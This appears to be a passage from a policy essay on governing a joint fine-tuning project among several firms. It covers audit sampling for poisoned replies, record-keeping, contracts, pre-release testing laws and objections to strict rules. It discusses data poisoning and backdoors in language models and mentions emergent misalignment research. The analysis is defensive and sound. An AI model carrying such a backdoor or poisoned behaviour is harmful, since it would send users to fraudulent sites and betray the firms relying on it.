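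Keeping records takes little storage. If an adapter covers 64 matrices of the size used earlier, each update contains about 17 million numbers, or 34 megabytes. Ten firms taking part in 100 rounds would produce 34 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. With secure aggregation, the coordinator has no separate updates to store, so each firm would have to keep its own and publish a fingerprint of it in every round. The parties would also need to set a date for deleting the records, because the GDPR doesn't allow them to keep personal data longer than necessary.

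A local auditor could detect crude poisoning quickly. If 50 of a firm's 500 replies send customers to a fraudulent site, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Reading the sample takes 15 minutes at half a minute per reply. If only five replies are poisoned, the auditor needs to read 225 for a similar chance, which takes almost two hours. The auditor must also check where the links lead, because the wording of a poisoned reply may be polite. Auditors in different countries could exchange statistical summaries, such as the averaged activations that Wang, Xu and colleagues used, to get some idea of what the combined data would do.

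A contract that grants a right to inspect should also require each firm to publish a fingerprint of its file beforehand, and should let the inspector repeat some of the training. The ten firms could add these terms to their agreement now. But strangers in an open run are unlikely to sign a contract, and some may be impossible to sue.

A law could require whoever offers the assistant to the public to test it before release, whether the base model was open or closed and however little computing the fine-tuning took. The law should set a maximum failure rate in advance, since developers might otherwise repeat a test until the model passes.

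Ansari notes that none of the EU, the US and the UK has an independent technical way to check whether developers have got around a computing threshold by fine-tuning or by dividing the training among several sites. Any new rule based on such a threshold would have the same weakness. Rules that depend on a product's use or on who contributes avoid this problem.

### Objections

*Fixed compliance costs would burden small contributors most.* If paperwork and an audit cost each firm €5,000, a firm with 500 examples would pay €10 per example and one with 50,000 would pay €0.10. Small firms might leave, and the shared model would lose examples of rare faults that only their customers report.

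The EU often answers complaints about the burden on small firms with lighter duties. For example, small companies can list fewer of the websites they scraped when they summarize their training data. But exempting small files here would be a mistake, because a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to create a backdoor, and they would fit in one firm's file of 500 examples. It would be better to share the cost according to firms' size or revenue and give everyone the same free screening software.

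*Audits could become surveillance of lawful research.* Security firms fine-tune models to find weaknesses in software, and the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment deliberately trained models on insecure code. A rule against harmful training data could have blocked their work. Records and shared warnings would also reveal what a company is working on, perhaps to its competitors.

Lawmakers can reduce this danger by regulating the release of harmful models instead of the possession of harmful data. Services could offer verified researchers a separate route with closer monitoring, and providers could share facts about suspended accounts without sharing files. Somebody would still have to decide who counts as a researcher, and people outside universities and companies would probably find it harder to qualify. A right to appeal would help, although the person appealing might have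 to disclose the data in question.

The most serious objection to strict rules for fine-tuning services is that customers would switch to open-weight models, which are only a few months behind closed ones. Customers who fine-tune on their own machines escape identity checks, screening and record-keeping.

According to the European Commission, a developer can verify who downloads a model and still benefit from the EU's exemptions for open-source models, as long as the developer doesn't discriminate unfairly. The licence may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, provided the restrictions are proportionate. But these measures only slow the model's spread, since the licence must allow people to pass it on.

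The objection is also weaker against rules for the ten firms' joint project. The firms want customers to trust their assistant, so they have a reason to accept audits and pre-release tests whichever base model they choose. Someone who fine-tunes an open model alone and keeps it private has no partner to demand an audit, and the authorities may learn of the model only when they investigate harm it has caused.
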